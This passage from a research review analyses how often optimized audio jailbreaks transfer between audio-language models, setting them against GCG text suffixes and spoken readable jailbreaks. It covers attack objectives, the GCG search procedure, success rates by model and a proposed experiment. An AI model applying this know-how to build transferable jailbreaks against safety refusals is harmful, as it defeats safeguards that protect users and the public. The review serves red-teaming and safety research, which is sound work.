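Studies of other attacks cover more kinds of relationship between models. None of these attacks has to overcome a refusal, so their transfer rates are not estimates of how often a jailbreak would transfer.

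Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, altered speech to cause transcription errors in a public recognizer, then played it to copies of that recognizer that they had trained further. *Hearing the Unspoken* had the same goal but used recognizers that different groups had trained. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, made a short sound that makes Whisper return an empty transcript. Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, altered video soundtracks so that models answered questions about the videos incorrectly.

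| Study | Relationship between the models | Result on the surrogate | Result on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nafez and colleagues | A recognizer and copies trained further | 136% word error rate (25% without attack) | 93% (16% without attack) |
| *Hearing the Unspoken* | wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT: similar design, separate training | Up to 36% word error rate (2% without attack) | Up to 19% (2% without attack) |
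| *Hearing the Unspoken* | wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT to Whisper-small: different design | Up to 36% word error rate (2% without attack) | Within about 1.5 points of the 4% without attack |
| Raina and colleagues | Different sizes of Whisper: same design, separate weights | Over 97% of clips silenced | 0% for all six combinations tested |
| Hussain and colleagues | VideoLLaMA2 to Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni: different encoders | 10.27% of correct answers changed to wrong ones | 4.61% and 3.62% |

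(Word error rates can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.)

Transfer is strongest between a recognizer and its copies. The figures in the table are averages over three languages and four recognizers, two of them versions of Whisper. The attack added 111 percentage points to the error rate of the original recognizers and 76 to that of the copies, about two thirds as much.

More training on ordinary speech did little to protect models from attack. When Nafez and colleagues trained copies of Whisper-medium and another recognizer on up to 1,000 hours of Polish, the error rate under attack was about 82%, only 4 to 5 percentage points lower than after 30 hours. Their defence, which also trains on recordings altered to mislead the original recognizer, cut the average error rate under attack from 93% to 28%. The amount of further training is therefore a poor guide to how much a model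 still shares its parent's weaknesses.

This is relevant to models such as Qwen2-Audio, whose encoders are modified versions of Whisper's and may well have kept many of its weaknesses. But a retrained recognizer also keeps the original decoder, whereas an audio-language model connects the encoder to an adapter and a backbone that Whisper never had.

The results for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT show that attacks can transfer between models that share no weights. Both recognizers work directly on the waveform and produce their output frame by frame, and both were trained on large amounts of untranscribed speech. Random noise of the same strength barely changed wav2vec 2.0's error rate, so the optimization probably caused the errors on HuBERT.

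Whisper-small differs from both recognizers in almost every respect. It takes a spectrogram as input, was trained on transcribed speech, and uses the preceding words to predict each new one. The near-zero transfer to Whisper-small could therefore mean that the attack transfers only to models with a similar design, or that Whisper is hard to disturb with perturbations this quiet. *Hearing the Unspoken* tentatively attributes the result to Whisper's architecture. Optimizing an attack of the same strength on Whisper-small itself would help distinguish these explanations.

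### Does a shared design help without shared weights?

*Muting Whisper* provides the best evidence that a shared design can fail to predict transfer. Raina and colleagues optimized a 0.64-second sound that makes one size of Whisper return an empty transcript when the sound is played before speech. They tested sounds optimized on the tiny model on the base, small and medium models, and sounds optimized on the medium model on the three smaller ones. None of the sounds muted any clip on these other models, and the average transcript length did not change.

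The attack's goal may have been unusually difficult to transfer. Whisper stops transcribing when it outputs a special end marker, and the attack has to make that marker the first output. Every size of Whisper has learned to recognize the sounds of ordinary words, but the end marker has no sound, so each model may have its own accidental "sound" for it. Raina and colleagues give this as the reason the attack failed to transfer. A jailbreak aims for a compliant answer made of ordinary words, so this explanation does not carry over directly.

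Their own test only partly supports the explanation. They measured where the end marker's internal vector lies relative to the vectors of ordinary words, and how much that position differs between two models. If the difference is no more than two standard deviations above the average for ordinary words, they expect that some sound can silence both models. By that rule, such a sound should exist for five of the six combinations they tested, but optimizing on one model did not find it for any of them. Two models can apparently share a weakness that an attack on one of them does not exploit.

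*SOUNDBREAK* adds only ambiguous evidence that different encoders prevent transfer. Audio optimized on VideoLLaMA2 changed 4.61% of Qwen2.5-Omni's correct answers, less than half its rate on VideoLLaMA2, but audio optimized on Qwen2.5-Omni itself changed only 5.10%. On Qwen3-Omni, the rates were 3.62% for the transferred audio and 4.40% for the direct attack. The transferred audio did nearly as well as a direct attack on both targets, so the low rates are better evidence of the targets' resistance to this attack than of any effect of their encoders.

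Distortion could also explain some of the changed answers. By Hussain and colleagues' measure, the perturbation made on VideoLLaMA2 had about 14 times the energy of the original sound. They don't report a comparison with random noise of the same strength. Whisper's error rate on their perturbations mainly tracked how badly each one distorted the sound, not which part of the original model the attack targeted.

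Hussain and colleagues also attacked the encoders directly, altering sounds so that an encoder's output pointed in a different direction from its output for the original. They conclude that these attacks are specific to one encoder. The VideoLLaMA2 results fit that conclusion, since cosine similarity fell to 0.50 on the model's own encoder (1 means no change in direction) and stayed higher on the others. But audio made on Qwen3-Omni hardly affected that model's own encoder (0.93) and apparently affected the other encoders more. Hussain and colleagues give no success rates for playing these encoder attacks to another model, so it is unclear whether such shifts would have changed any answers.

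A similar design sometimes helps attacks transfer and sometimes has no effect. Weights inherited from a common parent helped a great deal in the one study that tested them directly, but the copies in that study, by Nafez and colleagues, inherited the whole recognizer. The *SpeechGuard* models are closer to the case that matters for jailbreaks because they shared an encoder but not an adapter, and far less of the attack carried over between them. The two attacks had different goals and stopping rules, so the comparison only suggests that much of the attack is lost in the parts after the encoder.

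## Does a shared language model, or the target itself, predict which transfers succeed?

A shared language backbone may help a little. In the ten-model test, transferred audio succeeded about 6.5 percentage points more often than average when the surrogate and target had the same backbone, but three of the 71 results account for all of that difference. The target is a much better predictor of success. Some models resisted audio from every surrogate, and these were mostly the models that refused harmful speech most reliably before any attack.

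### Why a shared backbone ought to help

Most developers build an audio-language model on a text model (the backbone) that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. If the backbone retains this behavior, two models with the same backbone should refuse for similar reasons, and audio that jailbreaks one should be more likely to jailbreak the other.

But training a language model on speech can weaken its refusals. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) put 350 harmful questions to Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and the text model behind both, Qwen-7B-Chat. When the questions were written and came with an instruction to give detailed steps, the text model answered harmfully on 7% of attempts, Qwen-Audio on 19% and Qwen2-Audio on 11%. With spoken questions, the rates rose to 57% for Qwen-Audio and 28% for Qwen2-Audio, a large difference between two models built on the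 same text model.

DiVA and LLaMA-Omni are an even clearer example. According to Peng and colleagues, both use Whisper-large-v3 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone (version 3 in DiVA, 3.1 in LLaMA-Omni). Plain harmful requests succeeded at similar rates as text, 5.3% on DiVA and 9.6% on LLaMA-Omni, but as speech they succeeded at 7.7% and 58.9% respectively. LLaMA-Omni's backbone can evidently still refuse harmful requests, but it often doesn't when they are spoken.

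### Regrouping the ten-model results by backbone

The table compares each same-backbone result with the target's average over all surrogates, as in the test for shared encoders. *VoiceBench* (2024), a benchmark for voice assistants, confirms which backbones LLaMA-Omni and the two Mini-Omni models use.

| Backbone | Audio from | Played to | Transfer rate | Target's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
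| Qwen2-0.5B | Mini-Omni | Mini-Omni2 | 22.6% | 8.3% | +14.3 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Mini-Omni2 | Mini-Omni | 20.3% | 14.7% | +5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LLaMA-Omni | ICHIGO | 37.0% | 24.1% | +12.9 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio | 0.0% | 0.5% | −0.5 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-Audio | 12.5% | 12.3% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, different versions | BLSP | LLaSM | 1.5% | 2.0% | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, different versions | LLaSM | BLSP | 30.8% | 37.4% | −6.6 |

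The first five results are on average 6.5 points above their targets' averages. Weighting them by the inferred number of requests lowers this only to 5.9. The two Llama 2 results are a looser match because LLaSM uses a Chinese version of the model. Including them lowers the unweighted average to 3.6.

Random groupings rarely match the strict grouping's advantage. Of the 840 ways to form two pairs from the eight surrogates and give ICHIGO a partner from the rest, 37 (4%) produce an advantage at least as large. Adding a third pair to represent the Llama 2 models raises the share to 12%. The share for shared encoders was 28%, so the evidence that a shared backbone predicts transfer is somewhat better, though still not strong.

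The individual results are also less reliable than the average. LLaMA-Omni was the best surrogate for ICHIGO by only one request, with 10 successes out of 27 compared with 9 for Qwen-Audio. The Mini-Omni models are each other's best surrogates on single attempts. But when one success in ten attempts is enough, attacks on Mini-Omni succeeded for 23 of 40 requests with Qwen-Audio as the surrogate and 22 with Mini-Omni2.

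The Mini-Omni models also share an encoder. The next table sorts all 71 results by which parts the two models have in common, using the strict definition of a shared backbone. Each cell shows the average difference between the results and their targets' averages.

| | Different backbones | Same backbone |
|---|---|---|
| **Different encoders** | −0.5 (54 results) | +4.2 (3 results) |
| **Same encoder** | −0.4 (12 results) | +9.9 (2 results) |

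The Mini-Omni models share both an encoder and a language model, so their advantage could come from either. Without this pair, only LLaMA-Omni and ICHIGO support a backbone effect, because the two Qwen results are average. About 18% of random groupings then predict transfer as well as the real one.

*SpeechGuard* is a better test because it holds the encoder constant. On each of the four Amazon models, the most successful audio came from the other model with the same backbone. Transfer rates averaged 10.3% between models with the same backbone and 6.9% between models with different ones. If the backbone made no difference, this would happen on all four targets about once in 81 times. However, the lead on S-Mistral-FT was only one recording, and the average difference of about 3.4 points is small.

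The exception in Wang and colleagues' test shows no such gain, since the perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni worked about equally well on LLaMA-Omni2, which has the same backbone, and on MERaLiON, which doesn't.

### How much depends on the target

In the ten-model test, transfer rates varied far more between targets than between surrogates. The choice of target accounts for about 76% of the variance in the 71 rates, and the choice of surrogate for about 6%. Audio optimized on SALMONN, the best surrogate on average, succeeded in 54% of attempts against BLSP and less than 1% against Qwen2-Audio.

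One way to picture this is to give each target $t$ a margin $m_{it}$, the size of the push it would take to make the target comply with request $i$. If the recording made on surrogate $s$ supplies a push $p_{ist}$, the attack succeeds when

$$p_{ist} > m_{it}.$$

If margins differ more between targets than pushes differ between surrogates, whether a transfer succeeds will depend mostly on the target. The formula is a big simplification, since the push also depends on the target, but it helps explain why the comparison between targets is not entirely fair.

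Chen and colleagues scored each target only on the requests it refused without an attack, which removes every request with a margin of zero or less. This apparently left all 50 requests for Qwen2-Audio but only 13 for BLSP. Those 13 may be unusually blatant, since even a permissive model refused them, and in that case BLSP's rate understates how easy it is to attack. But BLSP may also have refused them by narrow margins that almost any attack would overcome, which would make transfer look stronger than it is. We cannot tell from the published rates which effect is larger. Rescoring all ten targets on the same requests would not settle it either, because SALMONN seems to have refused only three of the 50.

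Some requests failed without being refused. Yang, Qu and colleagues examined how answers began and found that Qwen2-Audio's harmless answers were mostly explicit refusals, while SALMONN and Qwen-Audio tended to attempt an answer but produce something irrelevant. If a model only misinterpreted a request, an altered recording may succeed because the model interprets it correctly on another try, with no refusal to overcome.

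Even so, models that refused more of the unaltered requests generally resisted transferred audio better. Across the ten targets, the inferred number of refused requests and the average transfer rate have a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). With only ten models, a correlation this strong could be due to chance.

Peng and colleagues provide a partly independent check, because they tested four of the same models on plain harmful speech with different requests and a different judge:

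| Target | Success of plain speech, Peng and colleagues | Average transfer rate, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.3% | 0.5% |
| SpeechGPT | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| SALMONN | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.9% | 20.4% |

The four models rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance once in 24 times. But SALMONN and LLaMA-Omni are nearly tied on transfer, and SALMONN's rate is based on three requests, so it is safer to conclude only that attacks transferred less often to the two models with strong refusals than to the two with weak refusals.

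### Why did Qwen2-Audio resist?

Qwen2-Audio is the extreme case, since it resisted audio optimized on every other model but not audio optimized on itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that transfer was low because Alibaba trained the model on private internal data.

Audio made on Qwen2-Audio transferred to other models about as well as audio from the average surrogate, only 0.4 points below the targets' averages. Qwen2-Audio's resistance to audio made on other models is therefore hard to explain by unusual training data alone. If private data made it process speech in an unusual way, its own audio would probably transfer badly too. A large margin would explain the resistance better, though private data could still be the cause if it included many examples of refusals.

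Independent tests mostly show that Qwen2-Audio refuses plain harmful speech well. Chen, Kim and colleagues measured a success rate below 1%, and Peng and colleagues found that it had the lowest rate of their ten open models. Yang, Qu and colleagues measured a much higher rate, 28%, but it was still the lowest of their four open models.

Qwen2-Audio also does not simply refuse everything that sounds dangerous. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combined harmful-sounding speech with background sounds that made the request innocent, such as the noise of an emergency response. Qwen2-Audio wrongly refused 17.8% of these recordings, the lowest rate of twelve models. It also had the best combined score for answering innocent requests and refusing harmful ones, and that score implies that it refused about 83% of the harmful speech.

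Qwen2-Audio's refusals are much weaker when text accompanies the audio. *SafeBench* (2024), a safety benchmark for multimodal models, rated it safer than Qwen-Audio on audio alone, but harmful requests succeeded 58.1% of the time when it received both audio and text. This may partly explain the 28%, since Yang, Qu and colleagues also gave the model a written instruction. Handwritten jailbreaks also work on Qwen2-Audio. In *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio-language models, it refused only 46.7% of spoken jailbreaks, while OpenAI's models refused at least 96.7%.

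The success of simple audio edits is harder to reconcile with a large margin. Peng and colleagues made 18 edited versions of each spoken request, for example by changing its speed or pitch or adding noise. For 34.1% of requests, at least one version succeeded on Qwen2-Audio, while all seven sets of transferred recordings together succeeded on at most 12%. The two results come from different requests and judges, but strong refusals should have stopped the simple edits as well.

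The transferred audio may have been too damaged for Qwen2-Audio to understand. Chen and colleagues did not limit the loudness of the changes, and a model that cannot make out a request may give an answer that is neither a refusal nor harmful. They don't report how many of the failed answers were refusals. Someone with the 3,500 answers could check by counting those that open with an apology or another standard refusal phrase, which Yang, Qu and colleagues found to be typical of this model. If most of the failures were refusals, that would support the large-margin explanation, but we could learn little about Qwen2-Audio's safety training from the low rate if most were confused answers.

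Qwen2-Audio may also resist transfer because only precisely fitted audio works on it. When Chen and colleagues replaced request-specific audio with one perturbation reused on every request, the white-box rate on Qwen2-Audio fell from 84% to 32%, the largest drop among the eight surrogates. LLaSM, which also resisted transfer, had the second-largest drop, from 86% to 44%. But BLSP, the easiest target for transferred audio, dropped almost as much, from 69% to 30%, so sensitivity to fit can't be the whole explanation. The reused perturbation also had a loudness limit that the request-specific audio did not.

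Chen, Kim and colleagues tested transfer between Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni with a different attack and found none in either direction. LLaMA-Omni is poor at refusing harmful spoken requests, so weak refusals in the target are evidently not enough for transfer, at least with the fairly quiet perturbations in that test.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Published models differ in too many ways at once to settle the question. A research group could instead build models from every combination of two encoders, two backbones and two levels of refusal training on speech, keeping the adapter design and all other training data the same. Training each of the eight combinations twice, from different random starting points, would give 16 models and 240 ordered pairs of surrogate and target. Some pairs would differ in only one of these three factors. Pairs that differ only in their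 training runs would show how much transfer to expect in the best case.

The group could then fit a model such as

$$\operatorname{logit} r_{st} = \tau_t + \sigma_s + \beta_E e_{st} + \beta_B b_{st} + \beta_{EB}\, e_{st} b_{st},$$

where $r_{st}$ is the transfer rate and the logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. The terms $\tau_t$ and $\sigma_s$ measure how easy the target is to attack and how good the surrogate is. The variable $e_{st}$ is 1 if the two models share an encoder and 0 otherwise, and $b_{st}$ does the same for the backbone. Comparing $\tau_t$ between targets with light and strong refusal training would show how much that training matters. The last coefficient, $\beta_{EB}$, captures any extra benefit from sharing both parts, which the ten-model test could estimate only from the Mini-Omni pair.

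Every target should be tested on the same requests, chosen so that all 16 models refuse the plain recording in all ten attempts. With about 200 requests, a single comparison would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between transfer rates of 10% and 20%. Random noise as loud as the optimized changes would serve as a second baseline. Chen and colleagues report an average of 154 seconds per recording, so making all 3,200 recordings would take about 137 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the models.

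An easier version of this test could use DiVA and LLaMA-Omni. A group could optimize audio on a third model and play it to both, using only requests that both refuse. The two have the same encoder and nearly the same backbone, so a much higher transfer rate on LLaMA-Omni would suggest that the strength of the target's refusals matters more than its encoder or backbone. This evidence would be tentative at best, because their adapters and speech training also differ. The sample would also be fairly small, because LLaMA-Omni refused only about 100 of the 246 spoken requests in Peng and colleagues' test.

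## How do these rates compare with those of text suffixes?

Optimized audio transfers at roughly the same rates as text suffixes. Its average single-trial rate was 14% in the ten-model test, and a 2026 test of text suffixes measured rates of 6% and 15%. Tests following the first suffix results in 2023 found much weaker transfer between open models, including none to several with thorough refusal training. Suffixes' reputation for working on almost any model comes mainly from those 2023 results. Jailbreaks that reword a request in readable language often transfer better, and many still work when a speech synthesizer reads them aloud.

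### How a search finds a text suffix

A text suffix is a string of tokens that an attacker adds after a written request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known method for finding one, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). Like the audio attacks, it aims for a compliant opening $y$, so for a request $x$ and a suffix $s$ the search tries to minimize

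$$L(s) = -\log P_{\text{surrogate}}(y \mid x, s).$$

An attacker can move an audio reading slightly in whatever direction the gradient indicates. Tokens don't allow this, because the only possible change is to swap one for another. GCG therefore uses the gradient as a forecast. If position $i$ holds token $a$, the predicted effect of replacing it with token $b$ is

$$L(s_{a \to b}) - L(s) \approx g_i(b) - g_i(a),$$

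where $g_i(v)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the presence of token $v$ at that position. A swap is a large jump, so the forecast is often wrong. The search checks a sample of the promising swaps by running the model on them, keeps the best one and starts again. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish.

Minimizing the summed loss over many requests produces a universal suffix, the text counterpart of a universal perturbation. Zou and colleagues also summed the loss over several surrogate models, whereas the audio transfer tests used one surrogate at a time.

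### The claims of 2023

A single GCG suffix, optimized on 25 requests and tested on the same model, succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama 2 7B Chat.

Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on a pair of Vicuna models and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco models together, then tested their transfer with 388 new requests. They report success rates close to 100% on several open models they had not optimized against, but a much lower rate on ChatGLM-6B. The suffixes also worked on closed chatbots, including GPT-3.5, where the rate reached 87%.

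Those figures are counted generously. The main result for each open model is from the best of the three suffixes. The 87% is the share of requests broken by at least one of four suffixes, while the best of the three original suffixes reached only 47% alone. On Pythia-12B, the optimized suffixes had no measurable advantage over telling the model to start with an agreeable phrase.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (2024) also found strong transfer in a small test. A suffix shared by all requests succeeded on 98% of new requests on Vicuna and 87% on Mistral. On the requests used for optimization, the shared suffix reached 88% on Mistral. Suffixes tailored to single requests transferred much less well, falling from 99% on Vicuna to 51% on Mistral.

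However, Mistral may have been an easy target. In a later survey of ten models, Mistral-7B-Instruct had the highest average attack success rate. According to the 2024 paper itself, its method of scoring answers is also not robust.

### Replications with stricter counting

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the 2023 procedure and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They collected one answer to each of 25 varied requests from AdvBench and judged the answers with Llama Guard instead of searching for refusal phrases. They reported the gain, the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it.

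The average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B showed some transfer. These results are for the requests the suffixes were optimized on, which should be easier than new ones.

Suffixes transferred no better between models from the same family. Those made on Llama 2 7B Chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. But there was almost nothing to transfer from the 13B model, because GCG hardly worked on it even with direct access to its weights. Two of the three suffixes worked on no requests, and the average gain was 4 points, which implies that the third worked on three of 25.

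Meade and colleagues attribute the difference between targets to how the models were trained. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling learned through preference optimization, which compares better and worse answers. Models that had only learned to imitate good answers were much easier to break, even when they reliably refused plain requests. Saferpaca-7B, for example, gave harmful answers to only about 2% of plain requests across five test sets, yet suffixes optimized on other models often worked on it.

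This complicates the pattern in the audio results, where models that refused more plain requests generally resisted transfer better. A low baseline apparently doesn't guarantee low transfer. Qwen2-Audio also differs from Llama 2 13B in that direct optimization broke it easily.

Meade and colleagues dispute the general claim that a suffix made on one set of models will work on most others. They do not say that the 2023 results were wrong, and they reproduced some of them, including transfer to GPT-3.5.

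### Measurements from 2026

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, measured transfer for thirteen text attacks. It tested prompts made on four source models, one of them closed, against Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The attacks' average transfer rates ranged from 3.7% to 43.4%, with a mean of about 22%.

The survey lists GCG in its catalogue of attacks but did not test it. The most similar attack it tested was LLM-Adaptive, which combines a handwritten template with a search over tokens. LLM-Adaptive had the 43.4% rate and a transfer ratio of 0.46. The template may account for much of its success, so 43.4% is not an estimate for suffixes alone.

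Xu and colleagues' results also show how transfer ratios can mislead. An attack called DrAttack had by far the highest ratio, 2.62, but transferred only 11.4% of the time. Its ratio was large because the calculation divides by the success rate on the source model, and DrAttack had succeeded on just 2.5% of requests on one of the source models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested GCG suffixes in *Risk Under Pressure*, with Qwen3-8B as the target. The transfer rate was 15% on HarmBench's 200 requests and 6% on JailbreakBench's 100.

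The paper gives the surrogate as Tulu3-8B-DPO in its description of the setup, but as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a far smaller model, in the results, tables and figure captions. If the surrogate was Qwen2.5-0.5B, the white-box rates were 99% and 98%, and the transfer ratios are 0.15 and 0.06. If it was Tulu3-8B-DPO, the white-box rates were 52% and 58%, and the ratios are 0.29 and 0.10. Qwen seems more likely because the paper attributes every reported result to it.

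The rates count a request as a success if the current suffix worked at any of up to ten search steps, so they are closer to the chance that one of ten attempts works than to the chance that a single attempt does. Ten steps is also a very short search; Zou and colleagues ran hundreds. The same short search applied directly to Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of the target, succeeded on only 36% of HarmBench requests and 28% of JailbreakBench requests. Some of the drop from 99% to 15% therefore reflects a target that is harder to break by any route, as well as the change of model.

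### Text and audio side by side

The table lists the suffix results next to those for optimized audio. The figures for Meade and colleagues are gains in percentage points. The Ehghaghi rows are based on the assumption that Qwen2.5-0.5B was the surrogate.

| Study | Surrogate | Target | Requests and attempts | Judge | White-box rate | Transfer rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text suffixes** | | | | | | | |
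| *Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* | Vicuna | Mistral | One suffix per request | A method the paper calls not robust | 99% | 51% | 0.52 |
| The same paper | Vicuna | Mistral | New requests, one shared suffix | As above | 98% | 87% | 0.89 |
| Meade and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco models | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, Starling 7B | 25 requests, one answer each | Llama Guard | About 50 points or less for most suffixes | 0 points | 0 |
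| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-8B | 200 requests, up to ten suffixes each | Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 15% | 0.15 |
| The same paper | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-8B | 100 requests, up to ten suffixes each | Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 6% | 0.06 |
| **Optimized audio** | | | | | | | |
| Peri and colleagues | Four Amazon models | Each other | Up to 360 recordings, apparently one attempt | Claude 2.1 | 96% | 8% | 0.08 |
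| Chen and colleagues, single-trial | Eight models | Ten models | 3 to 50 requests, average of ten attempts | HarmBench classifier | 70% | 14% | 0.20 |
| The same paper, any-of-ten | Eight models | Ten models | 3 to 50 requests, best of ten attempts | HarmBench classifier | 81% | 27% | 0.33 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni | LLaMA-Omni2 | 104 requests, one attempt | Llama Guard 3 | 88% | 71% | 0.81 |
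| The same paper | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON-2 | 104 requests, one attempt | Llama Guard 3 | 88% | 70% | 0.80 |

No text row matches an audio row exactly, but two comparisons are reasonable. The first is between Ehghaghi and colleagues' text rates and the any-of-ten rate for audio. In both cases the attacker used one surrogate, tailored the attack to each request and had up to ten tries. Audio attacks transferred more often, at 27% against 15% and 6% for text. However, the text search was very short, and each of its ten tries used a different suffix instead of replaying a finished attack. The text rates also include any requests that the target would have answered anyway, which should have raised them.

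The other is between Meade and colleagues' gains and the single-trial rate for audio, after a conversion. Let $b$ be the share of requests that a target answers without an attack, and $q$ the transfer rate on the rest. The gain over all requests can then be no more than

$$\text{gain} \le (1-b)\,q,$$

because the attack cannot add successes among requests that already succeeded. With the inferred number of refused requests for each target, this puts the average gain from transferred audio at about 6 points at most. The best single result is about 20 points, which Meade and colleagues would consider quite significant for a suffix. On Qwen2-Audio, which apparently refused all 50 plain requests, the average gain was half a point, much like the zeros for text.

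The highest text and audio rates in the table are less comparable. Each used a single alteration on every request, but Mistral was probably an easy target, and the two audio rates are the exceptions among twelve model combinations. Distortion may also explain much of the audio success. These rows don't establish that audio transfers nearly as well as text, and the 2023 claims don't establish that it transfers much worse.

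### What happens when a text attack becomes speech?

Spoken text attacks allow a more direct comparison because researchers can test them on the same audio-language models as optimized audio. Chen and colleagues found that jailbreaks written for text models succeeded 42.7% of the time on those models, but only 9.1% of the time when read aloud to audio-language models.

Most of the attacks still worked on systems that transcribe the audio and pass the text to a language model, so speech synthesis alone did not make them fail. The drop in success on audio-language models must come largely from how those models process speech, or from differences between their backbones and the text models. On these mostly early speech models, spoken text attacks did no better on average than transferred optimized audio, though the two averages may cover different models and requests.

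Wang and colleagues got much higher rates on four mostly newer models. Across 416 pairs of request and model, plain speech succeeded 17.79% of the time, spoken GCG 36.30% and spoken AutoDAN 75.72%. Like GCG, AutoDAN optimizes text, but it starts from handwritten jailbreaks and keeps the result readable.

The description of these baselines does not name the model used to optimize the text. Text optimized on a target's own backbone would be transferring to a more similar model than text optimized on an unrelated one. The figures are therefore good evidence about spoken attacks but uncertain evidence about transfer between models.

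Even so, this is the closest available comparison between text and audio, because both used the same targets, speech synthesizer and judge, with one attempt per request. Spoken AutoDAN's average was higher than either of the two exceptional rates for transferred perturbations. Since success rates fell in most of the other combinations, a typical transferred perturbation probably did considerably worse than spoken AutoDAN.

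The result for spoken GCG is harder to interpret. It succeeded twice as often as plain speech, but a string of nonsense after the request might weaken refusals even if it isn't optimized. A single random edit to the sound did better than spoken GCG's average on three of the same models. The natural control would be to read out a random string of tokens after the request.

### Readable jailbreaks on newer models

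In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026, another group with a lead author named Chen) tested three readable jailbreaks, both written and spoken, on five models that accept text and audio. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, AutoDAN-Turbo has a language model develop and reuse strategies, and ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task. None of them needs gradients from the speech model.

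The researchers also took prompts that had worked on Qwen3-Omni and tried them on the other models. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores for the open models only, calculated from the published results. These scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, so they are not success rates.

| Attack | Written, tested directly (4 models) | Spoken, tested directly (4 models) | Written, transferred from Qwen3-Omni (3 models) | Spoken, transferred from Qwen3-Omni (3 models) |
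|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.06 | not reported | not reported |
| PAP | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

These scores indicate strong transfer, but the selection of prompts inflates them. Chen, Yu and colleagues transferred only prompts that had scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni, which is why ReNeLLM appears to do better after transfer than when tested directly. They had more than 70 such prompts per attack, from a set of 100 requests. If every discarded prompt had scored zero, spoken PAP would still have averaged at least 0.47.

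Two of the three open targets were versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, from the same developer as the surrogate. Spoken PAP scored 0.81 on both but only 0.40 on the third, InteractiveOmni. It scored just 0.35 when tested on InteractiveOmni directly, so the change of model apparently didn't cause the low score. Most of the loss came from the change from text to speech, since written PAP scored 0.83 on the same model.

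Measured rates also depend heavily on the choice of judge. Across all five models, 94% of the answers to spoken ReNeLLM prompts contained no refusal phrase, but their average StrongREJECT score was 0.45. The early GCG work also relied partly on searches for refusal phrases, which is one more reason to be careful with its highest rates.

### Why some jailbreaks survive being spoken

Chen, Yu and colleagues explain the differences by how similarly a model represents the written and spoken versions of a prompt. If $\delta$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of internal representations (zero means they are identical), the probabilities of a harmful answer satisfy

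$$|p_{\text{audio}} - p_{\text{text}}| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimated divergence for PAP was 0.02, which limits the gap to 0.10, and the score fell by 0.09. For AutoDAN-Turbo, the estimate was 0.22, which limits the gap to 0.33, and the score fell by 0.25. For ReNeLLM, the estimate was 3.33, which gives a limit above 1 and so rules nothing out. Its score fell by 0.26.

The bound implies that similar representations produce similar behaviour, but not that different representations produce different answers. Plain requests also had a low divergence between speech and text, and the model refused most of them in both forms, so refusals as well as jailbreaks can transfer when the two forms match closely.

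ReNeLLM depends on careful formatting, which a speech synthesizer cannot reproduce faithfully. GCG suffixes should be even harder to reproduce in speech because they depend on exact tokens. Two strings that sound alike can consist of different tokens, and some symbols have no obvious pronunciation. *The Alignment Curse* did not test GCG, but Wang and colleagues' rates of 36% for spoken GCG and 76% for spoken AutoDAN fit this explanation. A persuasive argument, by contrast, keeps much the same meaning when spoken.

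The age of the speech model probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Chen and colleagues' 9.1% comes largely from models released in 2023 and 2024, while most of the high scores come from later models trained more heavily to treat speech and text alike. Age doesn't fully predict the scores, though. Kang and colleagues' spoken AutoDAN attack worked well on Qwen2-Audio, an older model, but hardly ever on SpeechGPT, while the much newer InteractiveOmni lost most of its vulnerability to PAP when the prompts were spoken.

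## What could explain the weak transfer of optimized audio?

The best explanation so far is that audio-language models process ordinary speech similarly but differ on the strange sounds that optimization produces. Each model turns sound into its own internal vectors, so an attack fitted to one model's vectors may have little effect on another model. Experiments on image classifiers, text models and vision-language models support this idea, but apparently nobody has tested it directly on audio. It explains failed transfers better than successful ones, many of which may come from distortion or weak refusals.

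### Shared inputs and private representations

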